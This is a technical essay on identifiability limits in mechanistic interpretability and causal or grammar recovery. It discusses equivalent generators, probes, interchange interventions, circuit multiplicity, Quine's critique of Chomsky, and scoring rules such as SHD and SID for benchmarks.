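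The special place of X in the activations is therefore evidence that X is the middle variable. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the experiment can't recover X's precise causal role, and they distinguish causes within the network from causes behind the data. Changing the network's representation of X changes its prediction for Y₁ whichever of the three graphs produced the training data. Setting X itself would affect Y₁ only if X is a common cause of Y₁ and Y₂, or if the chain runs from Y₂ through X to Y₁. Adding triplets in which the researchers had set X, and marking them as such, would distinguish the three graphs.

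## What a model's internals can add

In the common-cause experiment, changing a transformer's activations helped explain its predictions but did not identify which of three equivalent graphs had produced its training data. Some people expect more from studying a network's internals because, although two grammars may agree on every string, a network trained on those strings must work in some particular way, which might match only one of the grammars.

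The network does work in some particular way. But the 1/k ceiling covers its workings too, as long as three premises hold:

1. Two generators give every possible observation the same probability.
2. The generator affects training only through the data.
3. The investigator learns about the generator only through the trained network.

A trained network is then equally likely to have any given property whichever generator the researchers planted. Of the two grammars for matched a's and b's, only one nests each ab inside a larger unit of the same kind. If 70% of networks trained on strings from that grammar develop an attention head that links each b to its matching a, then so do 70% of networks trained on strings from the other. Finding such a head therefore doesn't change the odds between the grammars, and by the third premise the investigator has no other evidence.

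The head is still a discovery about the network. It may explain how the network determines when to stop writing b's, which is part of recovering the *model's computation*. Recovering the *generator* means finding out what produced the training data. It is easy to mistake recovering the computation for recovering the generator, because in a testbed both may look like the same grammar.

### If training favours simple structure

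The most serious objection is that training favours some equivalent descriptions over others. It may favour networks with simple internal structure, and researchers usually plant simple generators, so the structure an investigator finds in a network may well be the planted one.

The two counters for strings with an even number of a's show what this kind of success amounts to. One has two states and the other has four. Suppose that 95% of networks trained on these strings track only whether the count is odd or even, while 5% keep a count up to four. By the argument above, these percentages are the same for both generators. If researchers plant the two-state counter in 90% of their experiments, an investigator who reports the number of states found in the network is right with probability

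$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

Always answering "two" without looking at the network is right 90% of the time. The investigator who reads the network is right 86% of the time overall, but only 5% of the time when the researchers plant the four-state counter. The overall score is high because researchers tend to plant what training tends to produce, and an experiment that planted less simple generators more often would show this.

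A defender could answer that simple generators are more common, both in testbeds and outside them, which would make the simplest member of the equivalence class a sensible guess. The investigator could make the same guess from the string probabilities alone, but reading a network might still save a lot of work, because searching all possible grammars for the simplest one that fits is slow.

Simplicity doesn't always distinguish between grammars, either. The left-branching and right-branching grammars for strings of a's have the same number of rules and symbols. Networks that read from left to right may tend to develop something closer to one of them, but they would do so whichever grammar had produced the strings.

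### Two probes on one network

Suppose an investigator trains one network on strings that both layered grammars from earlier generate, then fits one probe to each grammar's trees. Half of these strings have five symbols, such as abcba. The planted grammar divides them into an A and a B, while the rival divides them into a C and an A. Both grammars divide the other half, such as abba, into two A's.

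Each probe must predict the hidden symbol above every position, and the right answer depends only on whether the third symbol is c. If it is, the planted labels for the five positions are A A B B B and the rival labels are C C C A A. Otherwise, the string has four positions, and both grammars label them all A. A probe that can combine activations from all positions, like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, can therefore reach 100% on either set of labels. A probe on an untrained network would probably do as well, because the network's activations still carry the symbols of the string. If the investigator had fitted only the probe for the planted labels, its perfect score would have looked like a recovery of the planted grammar.

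The scores can also differ. Suppose each probe sees only the activations at the position it is labelling, and the network reads from left to right. At the first two positions, the network can't yet know whether a c is coming. The planted label there is always A, but the rival label may be A or C, with equal probability. These are the highest scores that such probes could reach:

| Direction of reading | Planted labels | Rival labels |
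|---|---|---|
| left to right | 100% | 78% |
| right to left | 78% | 100% |

In the first row, the planted grammar scores clearly higher than its rival. But if the researchers had planted the rival instead, the networks and scores would have been the same, and the true grammar would have had the lower score. The direction of reading determines which grammar scores higher. A gap between two probes is evidence about what the network has available at each position, and when both probes succeed there is no gap. The linear probes for belief states had the same weakness, since one set of activations could fit the beliefs of two equivalent hidden Markov models.

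In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 built a rich catalogue of information present in activations. They warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

### What changing the activations adds

A probe can read information that the network never uses. An *interchange intervention* is a causal test of whether the network uses that information. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a second input, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

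Suppose a probe can read the count up to four in a network trained on the even-count strings. One part of the network's activations might record odd or even, and another might separate 0 from 2 and 1 from 3. After three a's, the string can't stop. If researchers copy in the odd-or-even part from a run with two a's, and the network now allows the string to stop, its predictions depend on that part. If copying the other part never changes the predictions, the network predicts with two states, although a probe can find four. No probe score could have shown this, but the researchers still wouldn't know which counter had produced the strings.

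A causal test can't separate the descriptions given by the two layered grammars. After aba the network should predict b, and after abc it should predict a or b with equal probability. Copying the network's internal record of the c from the run on abc into the run on aba should therefore produce the predictions for abc. This changes an A into a B under the planted grammar and an A into a C under the rival. Both labels name the same fact about the string, so any result that supports one description also supports the other.

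Causal tests also depend on how freely researchers may search for the variable they want to change. A variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers usually apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, that gives the activations new coordinates. They make the replacement in those coordinates and convert the result back. Most studies use linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted and some fairly weak assumptions hold, every network perfectly matches every algorithm for the task.

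In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With flexible enough maps, they aligned an algorithm for this task with language models that had random weights, and the interchange interventions gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. They also aligned it with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map carries some information. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but networks seem to encode some things nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

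### Quine's schoolboys

Linguists and philosophers had a version of this dispute about people long before transformers. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two Danish schools that teach English from different grammars. The two grammars generate the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, but neither guides them, because hardly any of them learned English from rules.

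Quine was criticizing Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers follow one particular system of rules without being able to state it. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC, just as "the red barn" can be divided into "the red" and "barn" or into "the" and "red barn". On Chomsky's view, only one division is right for a given speaker. Quine asked what evidence could decide between them. Asking speakers which parts are "real" doesn't help, because it isn't clear what that question means. Judgements about which strings are sentences don't help either, since the grammars agree on all of them. Quine allowed that other behaviour might help, such as a speaker's willingness to accept some transformations or inferences and not others.

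Quine also considered the possibility that any equivalent alternative to the natural grammar would be impossibly complicated. He replied that grammarians could then go on choosing the simplest grammar that generates the right sentences, and that the claim about what is in the speaker's mind would add nothing. The same reply applies to an investigator who reads the simplest grammar out of a network.

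The schoolboys' teachers gave them the rules as well as the sentences, so a boy who can recite a rule shows which book the school used. A testbed network trained on strings is like the native speaker, who learned from sentences without being given the rules.

Higginbotham (1982), in *Noam Chomsky's Linguistic Theory*, explains the view that Quine attacked. On this view, a grammar describes a speaker's cognitive state, which is separate from the speaker's behaviour, and the description is either true or false. According to Higginbotham, Chomsky saw no good grounds for scepticism about this. Chomsky also held that all children start from the same initial state, called universal grammar, which limits the possible grammars and helps select among them. Evidence from other languages can therefore bear on the grammar of English, because it shows what kinds of grammar children acquire. King, in *Quine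 and Chomsky*, reports a consensus that Chomsky answered Quine successfully but argues that the answer was inadequate.

Both sides can be right about the generators. Chomsky may be right that a speaker has one grammar and not another. But in an essay on chomsky.info, he writes that universal grammar can be viewed as a mapping from external data to the internal state the learner reaches. If two communities with different but equivalent grammars give a child the same sentences, the child will reach the same state in either one. The child's grammar is then a fact about the child, and it may differ from the parents' grammar.

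According to Wright (1986), Gareth Evans proposed in 1981 that a theory of what speakers know must reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that underlie their linguistic dispositions. Evans's example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meanings of all hundred sentences. Another gives the meaning of each of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. The theories agree about every sentence, but they fit different kinds of speaker. If damage to one part of the brain makes a speaker lose all ten sentences that contain a certain name, the speaker probably had a single state for that name. A speaker who had memorised the list could lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine.

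Researchers can do the same to a network by switching off one component and checking which sentences the network then gets wrong. This is a good answer to Quine's demand for evidence, and it lets experiments investigate the network's grammar. It doesn't reveal the teacher's grammar, because someone reading a hundred sentences and their meanings from a list could train both kinds of speaker.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

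Evans's proposal works best if a network's causal structure fits only one theory. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standard criteria of mechanistic interpretability are strict enough to single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check all, or at least a large share, of the candidate explanations.

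Two strategies for explaining a network are *where-then-what* and *what-then-where*. In *where-then-what*, researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. In *what-then-where*, they start with an algorithm and search for groups of neurons that represent its variables, testing candidates with interchange interventions.

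Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These algorithms differ in their intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, "at least one" and "both" are true in the first algorithm, but both conditions in the second are false.

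In this one network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543. Even a single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.25 count as 1, and AND if the cutoff is 0.65. Both interpretations are consistent with everything the neuron does, provided the next layer has a matching interpretation.

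When Méloux and colleagues began the search with algorithms instead, they tested only two candidates, and both matched the network perfectly under interventions, in 159 different placements. So even a perfect result on the causal test did not show which algorithm the network runs or where.

They repeated this with many networks trained on different logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search excluded circuits that used more than 70% of the network.

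These numbers somewhat overstate the problem, because the search counts two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection. The task is also tiny, with only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match. The number of explanations fell as the networks had to compute more gates at once, up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks would exclude more candidates. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209 of them, since any circuit for the earlier layers could continue through each of these.

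### Do the extra explanations matter?

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it correctly predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to fix a fault in a network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to report which grammar the network has learned.

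Another reply is to prefer the smallest explanation. In the experiments, this wasn't enough to single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example that shows why. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. A circuit with only A reproduces this output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so size can't be used to choose between them.

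Experiments on single neurons settle this case. When X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the real network still outputs 1 because B is intact, but the circuit that contains only A predicts 0. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit that contains only B, so the circuit with both neurons is the one that remains. It is the correct explanation here, and a preference for small circuits would have excluded it.

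An investigator can always run another intervention on a network, and a stricter test may eliminate explanations of the network that passed an easier one. But no intervention on the network can distinguish between two equivalent generators of its training data.

Researchers have since found competing circuits in real language models, but they disagree about what the circuits mean. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. The proof relies on the number of possible subsets of connections. Thirty connections have about a billion subsets, so many of them must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's decision isn't close, the small differences between these outputs don't change the answer.

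Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different connections work differently. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers drew the symbols from common or rare words and used a standard algorithm to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but connections found only in the circuits for one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough on their own to give at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks from an equivalence class of interchangeable circuits.

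To check that their tests could find a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected two mechanisms in these models. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or ones at a finer level than whole components.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that the circuits it obtained by varying defensible analysis choices were not interchangeable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a search through every subset of certain groups of neurons found that alternative circuits were common when the language model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident. Two common ways of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, disagreed completely about the same neurons. Some of the variety may also be statistical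 noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies so much between inputs that small changes in the data or settings can produce a very different circuit. Two circuits that look different may therefore reflect one mechanism, two mechanisms or a noisy measurement, and researchers have to test which by trying each circuit on the other's inputs.

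### Bracket languages and the missing stack

All these studies concern how many explanations fit one network. Networks trained on the same data can also work differently, so the generator doesn't determine the computation. The computation doesn't reveal the generator either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether a binary sequence has had an odd or even number of 1s, which takes an automaton with two states. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, judged by interchange interventions, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

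An earlier study found the same thing in a language where people strongly expect a particular algorithm. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets of several types, such as [()]. The textbook method puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when its partner arrives, so the top bracket is always the next one to close. Earlier work had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last bracket still open.

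Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer does not need this. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. A closed pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so the two brackets' contributions to the second layer must cancel. If attention weights an opening bracket twice as heavily as its closing partner, the network can still cancel them by making the closing bracket's contribution, before weighting, twice as large and opposite in sign. This ratio of attention weights must stay the same whichever bracket the network is processing, a requirement Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. With some technical assumptions, the condition is necessary for perfect prediction on strings of every length, and it is sufficient if the other weights are chosen suitably.

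A wide variety of attention patterns meet this condition, including one that pays equal attention to every earlier bracket. In the prefix [(), for example, the contributions of ( and ) cancel and leave only [, the bracket that must close next. If several brackets are still open, their depths show which one is innermost. The network has the information that a stack would provide, but someone inspecting its attention weights would see only a uniform pattern.

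Trained networks showed this variety too. In experiments that varied the architecture and the data, transformers that predicted almost perfectly did not typically have stack-like attention. Wen and colleagues print four examples with accuracy above 97%, and none has an attention pattern that quite matches a stack. An investigator who looked for a stack and didn't find one might wrongly conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

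The paper's title refers to methods that look at one component at a time, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work that explains a whole network. Their own condition is a good example of such an explanation, since it concerns how attention weights and contributions fit together. Networks that came closer to satisfying the condition generalised better, and penalising violations of it during training improved the networks' predictions on longer strings.

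### Where equal loss leaves room

That last result suggests that reading a network can help us predict how it behaves on inputs the generator rarely or never produces, even if we learn nothing about the generator. The model's computation determines that behavior, while the training data leave it open.

One example is the transformers that Reizinger and colleagues tested on impossible prompts such as abaa. In the language of matched a's and b's, every string has equal numbers of each letter, and no a follows a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, and they tested whether a model would still follow the first. The model trained without extra examples often did, while a network with random weights never did. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this success to inductive bias, the tendency of the architecture and training method to produce some solutions and not others.

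Someone who understood the computation might be able to predict how a particular network would complete abaa. If the network keeps a running difference between the number of a's and b's, it should add bb. If it only matches the first run of a's against the first run of b's, it might stop at once. But both grammars for this language give abaa probability zero, so neither completion is evidence for one grammar over the other.

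The same freedom exists, to a lesser degree, for prompts that are possible but very rare. Suppose a kind of prompt has a probability of one in a million, and the generator follows it with a certain answer 90% of the time. A model that gives this answer only 1% of the time, and is otherwise perfect, has a divergence of about 0.0000055 bits, which no ordinary test would detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about learning from examples in the prompt. Given a distribution that supports such learning, they construct another, arbitrarily close to it, that gets the answer wrong however many examples the prompt contains. The closer the second distribution has to be to the first, the longer the prompts it fails on.

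Two networks can give the same output for every possible prompt and still respond differently to fine-tuning, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes the same function with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. Suppose both versions are fine-tuned to output 2 when the input is 1, using squared error and a step size of 0.01. After one step, the first version outputs about 1.02 and the second about 2.00. This difference could have been predicted from the weights before fine-tuning, but not from any test of the outputs.

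## What counts as correct recovery

What counts as correct recovery depends on the purpose, because equivalent grammars or causal graphs are interchangeable for some uses and not for others. Similarly, the toy network with weights of 1 and 1 and the one with weights of 10 and 0.1 are interchangeable for someone who only needs their outputs, but not for someone who plans to fine-tune them. Researchers can require the exact grammar or graph that generated the training data, that grammar or graph up to renaming, its equivalence class, a canonical representative of the class, or matching answers to the questions a user will ask.

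### From exact matches to intended uses

*Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the strictest target. Language models try to reconstruct the method behind a published analysis, and the only correct answer is the procedure the original researchers used, even if another algorithm would give indistinguishable results. This target suits a historical question because scorers can check the source code or ask the people involved. An investigator with only a trained network has no such records and can determine the exact answer only if the equivalence class has a single member. With a larger class, exact matching rewards lucky guesses, leaks such as an informative column order, and familiarity with the structures researchers tend to plant.

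The mildest relaxation is to ignore the names of hidden symbols or states. Kori and Russo think strict identity is rarely the right target for *world models*, which predict how an environment changes, often in response to actions. Two such models may store a red block and a blue block in opposite slots and still make identical predictions. Recovery up to renaming is attainable for narrow classes, such as the anchored grammars that Clark and Fijalkow study. But the scorer has to search for the best matching of names, which can raise the score, so random baselines need the same search. With two hidden states, for example, labels that agree with the true ones 40% of the time agree 60% of the time once the names are swapped.

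When more than the names is ambiguous, the equivalence class is the natural target. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) gave causal discovery methods full marks for any member of the planted graph's Markov equivalence class, because comparing answers with the planted graph alone would distort the results. They generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs and scored every possible graph on each, using neural networks of the same kind that had produced the data. With 2,500 samples they recovered the right class for 34 datasets, and with 8,000 samples for 35. The scoring already allowed for equivalence, so equivalence doesn't explain the failures. The scoring may even have been too generous, because the data came from nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise, which usually determine the direction of the arrows. An investigator who knew this could in principle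 have recovered the whole graph.

If each class has a canonical representative, researchers can compare two classes by comparing their representatives. For example, they can reduce two automata to their smallest forms and check whether these match. For causal graphs, *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) describes a measure called SHD-C, which converts the planted and recovered graphs into CPDAGs and counts the differences. No program can compute a canonical representative for every context-free grammar, because comparing the representatives would then decide weak equivalence, which no algorithm can do. Where a representative exists, people may mistake it for the generator. An investigator who reports two states for the even-count strings is right about the smallest automaton, but the researchers may have planted one with four states.

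Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, argue that the right way to compare two causal graphs depends on what the graphs are for. Their SID is meant for predicting the effects of interventions. It counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the recovered graph wrongly predicts how setting the first variable affects the second. Agreement on a set of questions is attainable if every member of the class answers them the same way. A flawed graph can also score well. For example, a graph with many unnecessary arrows has an SID of zero if it contains all the true ones, since with enough data the extra arrows don't change the predicted effects. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also comparing the number of arrows.

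### One chain, three answers

Suppose researchers plant the earlier chain of noisy copies, now written X → Y → Z. Its equivalence class also contains X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. One method reports the reversed chain, another the whole class, and a third the planted chain.

| Scoring rule | X ← Y ← Z | Whole class | X → Y → Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | right |
| Same equivalence class | right | right | right |
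| Wrong edges, if a line without an arrowhead is an error | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong edges, if a line without an arrowhead is correct | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong effects (SID), out of 6 | 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 |

Exact matching counts only the third method as correct, although observational data give no reason to prefer its answer. If the researchers plant all three graphs equally often, guessing among them at random reaches the 1/k ceiling of one in three.

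The usual way to count wrong edges is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. Researchers disagree about how to apply it to a class of graphs that the data can't distinguish. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) and *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) count an undirected edge as an error if the true graph has an arrow there, while *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs* (2020) counts it as correct. Suppose the true graph is the chain X → Y → Z. Under the strict rule, reporting the class gives two errors, whereas guessing one of its members gives only one on average, so an investigator scores better by guessing than by reporting exactly what the data show. The SHD also gives the collider X → Y ← Z one error and the reversed chain two, even though, of these two graphs, the data rule out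 only the collider.

Comparing equivalence classes avoids both problems, but it gives all three methods a perfect score even though two of them report directions without evidence.

### When the user asks about setting X

Suppose a user wants to know how often Z will be 1 if someone sets X to 1. As before, the planted chain gives 74% and the other two graphs give 50%. Both values are possible if the user knows only the class, so recovering a graph in the right class is no longer enough. The reversed chain is wrong about all six possible effects because it misses the three that exist and predicts the three that don't. Peters and Bühlmann point out that the same is true of a chain of any length.

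Some questions still have the same answer for every graph in a class, as in the earlier drug-discovery problem. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, compute an effect under every graph in the class and report all the values. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the effect's size, and if all the values are positive, the effect must be positive. They applied this method to genes that might affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces, so that biologists could test the most promising ones. If one gene's possible effects are 0.4 and 0.9 and another's are 0 and 2, only the first gene is certain to have an effect.

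A faster version of their method finds the distinct values without listing every graph, but it doesn't record how many graphs give each value. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives an example in which one arrangement of arrows accounts for six of the ten graphs in a class. Such counts can be converted to probabilities if all the graphs were equally likely beforehand. For the chain, the answer of 74% would then have a probability of one third.

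The same issue arises when two grammars bracket a string differently. In strings of digits joined by minus signs, such as 8 − 4 − 2, one grammar may group the digits from the left and another from the right. With the same rule probabilities, the two grammars are distributionally equivalent, so they predict the next symbol equally well. But a user who wants to calculate the result needs to know the bracketing, because (8 − 4) − 2 is 2 and 8 − (4 − 2) is 6. Exact matching would reward an investigator for choosing the planted bracketing, even though the strings contain no evidence for it. Accepting either bracketing is fair to the investigator but doesn't tell the user which result is correct.

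In natural language, even the trees used for scoring are partly a matter of convention. In his doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, Clark calls it "overly onerous" to expect a learner to converge on one annotation scheme when annotators could have chosen many others.

### A separate target for each component

Kori and Russo apply this reasoning to each part of a world model separately. Their example is a robot that moves blocks on a tabletop and receives only images. The table lists some of these parts and how two models can differ in each and still count as equivalent.

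| Component | Allowed difference |
|---|---|
| Numbers that encode the scene | an invertible linear change of coordinates, plus a shift |
| Objects | the order in which the model stores them |
| Causal graph | any graph in the same Markov equivalence class |
| Effects of actions | a relabelling of states and actions that matches the rest of the model |
| Value of each outcome | none, once the states correspond |

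The components also have to be labelled consistently. Swapping the slots of the red and blue blocks is harmless if the command to push the red block applies to its new slot. Otherwise the robot pushes the blue block. If the same relabelling applies throughout the model, both versions lead to the same best plans.

Kori and Russo warn that this guarantee doesn't extend to the causal graph, because Markov equivalent graphs can imply different effects for the same action. They therefore propose using the weakest equivalence that preserves the intended prediction, intervention or decision. Knowing only a graph's equivalence class may be enough to forecast the next image but not to choose which block to push. Predictions that take actions as input aren't automatically causal either. If an operator tends to push blocks to the left when the table tilts that way, and nobody records the tilt, a model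 will attribute some of the tilt's effect to the push.

Their paper gives definitions and collects known results, but leaves a rigorous formalisation, algorithms and experiments to later work. Two other papers from 2026 prove when data are enough for particular kinds of model.

### Recovering the effects of actions

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study systems whose hidden state z changes with each action a according to

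$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \text{noise}.$$

The investigator sees only an unknown nonlinear function of the state, such as an image. An encoder estimates the state from observations, and a predictor forecasts the next estimate from the current one and the action. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, perfect training on unlimited data recovers the state and the average effect of every action, up to a rotation or reflection of the coordinates.

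The first condition limits how much the predictability of the next state can vary by direction. If λ_max is the predictable share of the variance in the most predictable direction, and λ_min is the share in the least predictable, then λ_min must exceed λ_max². For example, if λ_max is 0.8, λ_min must be above 0.64. This prevents the encoder from replacing part of the state with a nonlinear function that is easier to predict. In experiments, recovery improved smoothly across this boundary, so the condition, though sufficient, may not be necessary.

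The second condition is that actions still vary in every direction in any given state. Suppose the next state averages 0.5 times the current state plus 0.4 times the action, but an operator always sets the action equal to the state. The next state then averages 0.9 times the current one, and a model that ignores the action predicts it as well as the true model does. If someone sets the action to 1 when the state is 0, the next state averages 0.4, but the model that ignores the action predicts 0.

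A little independent variation in the actions makes their effect identifiable, but recovery remains fragile. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, a predictor's excess error can be 100 times as large on widely varied actions as on the training actions. In experiments with four kinds of observation, models trained without independent variation predicted familiar actions well but other actions badly. More variation also improved planning. The theorem assumes that each observation reveals the full state, that the dynamics are linear with normal noise, and that training forces the encoder's output to have a standard normal distribution.

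### Recovering a physical law

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, consider an object that circles a centre at radius 1 and speed 1. Inverse-square attraction and a spring-like pull, which grows in proportion to distance, can both produce exactly this orbit, so no recording of it can distinguish them, however long or precise. But if someone releases the object from rest at radius 2, it initially accelerates inwards at 1/4 under inverse-square attraction and at 2 under the spring-like pull. With one noisy measurement per release, the best test chooses the wrong law 24.5% of the time after one release and 0.3% after 16. More recordings of the circular orbit leave the error at 50%.

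They prove that an investigator can recover the law to any desired accuracy exactly when any two different candidate laws give different results in at least one permitted experiment. The result assumes that a finite list of candidates can approximate the whole class, that small changes to a candidate change its predictions only slightly, and that the measurement noise is normal and known. The candidates include possible sensors as well as laws. If the sensor's scale is unknown, a larger physical response measured by a less sensitive sensor can produce the same readings, for any input, as a smaller response measured by a more sensitive one. Measuring a known reference removes that ambiguity.

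An experiment that can separate two laws may take too many releases to be practical. At a release radius of about 1.03, a reading at time 0.6 is the same under both laws. Adding a reading at time 0.3 separates them, but reducing the error to 1% would take 22,772 releases. At a radius of 2, three releases with a single reading at time 0.6 are enough.

Yuan and Liu score a recovered law by its average squared error over a chosen range of states. If that range contained only the circular orbit, either law would score perfectly. Over radii from 1 to 2, an investigator who has seen only the orbit and guesses one of the two laws has an expected error of 0.62. Reporting the average of the two laws cuts this to 0.31, although the average is neither law. When scores measure numerical closeness, an answer the investigator knows is false can therefore score better on average than a guess that may be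 right.

### Too lenient or too strict?

Accepting an equivalence class may seem too lenient, because people often want a causal graph to predict the effects of interventions, and graphs in the same class give different predictions. Peters and Bühlmann's simulations lend this some support. They ran the PC algorithm, which outputs a class, on 100 datasets of 100 samples each from five-variable graphs. A random graph scored better than PC on only eight datasets when judged by SHD, but it scored better than the worst member of PC's class on 77 when judged by SID.

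A stricter score would not give PC the missing information, though. An algorithm that assumed equal noise variances, which was true in these simulations, averaged 1.7 wrong effects out of 20, while the best and worst members of PC's class averaged 4.3 and 7.7. Ten times as much data helped less than this assumption, improving PC's averages only to 3.0 and 6.7.

Peters and Bühlmann also define a version of SID that tests only the effects on which all members of the true class agree. The three-variable chain has no such effects, so every answer gets a perfect score, even a graph without arrows. Researchers who care about the effects on which the members disagree need a different experiment. Setting Y, for example, distinguishes all three graphs, which makes exact matching fair.

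The complaint that exact matching makes success impossible by design is justified when a benchmark plants one of several equivalent generators, supplies only data that can't separate them and treats anything below 100% as failure. But if the researchers report the ceiling, exact matching becomes a useful check for leaks. If they choose one of the three graphs at random in each of 30 trials, an investigator should name the planted graph about ten times. Getting 20 or more right would happen by chance about once in 5,000 such experiments, so it would be strong evidence that something other than the data had revealed the answer.

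*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* reports a recovered graph's distance from both the planted graph and its equivalence class. Readers need both scores to separate errors in describing the data from errors in edge directions that the data may not determine.

### Designing the experiment

Researchers should state the class of candidates, and what the investigator will know about it, before they train anything. The three-variable chain has no rivals if the investigator knows the order of the variables, two if not, and many more if hidden causes are possible. When the target is a network's computation, researchers must also specify the level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that different levels of abstraction give different interpretations of the same circuit. Méloux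 and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations.

The next step is to compute the ceiling on recovery. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* makes this practical for causal graphs, because it counts the graphs in a Markov equivalence class without listing them. For grammars, researchers only need to count the equivalent grammars they might use to generate the training data.

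The form of an answer can also limit its score. *Depth-bounding is effective* (2018) reports that, in a German corpus, trees with two branches at every node have nearly twice as many units as the annotators' trees. A system that produced only such trees would have a precision of just 0.51 and an F1 score of 0.675, even if it found every annotated unit. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) gives the equivalent maximum for English, 84.3 out of 100, alongside its results, so readers can judge a score of 60 against 84.3 rather than 100.

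If the best possible recovery is too coarse to answer the question, researchers can plant an identifiable generator or supply more data. Jahn and colleagues recommend stronger assumptions or interventions for causal graphs, whose equivalence classes can be very large. For grammars, the extra data can describe parse trees. The algorithm in *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (2020) uses queries for the probability of a string with a particular bracketing. If the planted grammar groups 8 − 4 − 2 from the left, the bracketing 8 − (4 − 2) has probability zero, so one query can reject the right-grouping grammar. A model trained only on strings can't answer these queries because it gives a probability for the string, not for each tree, so someone who knows the planted trees has to answer them.

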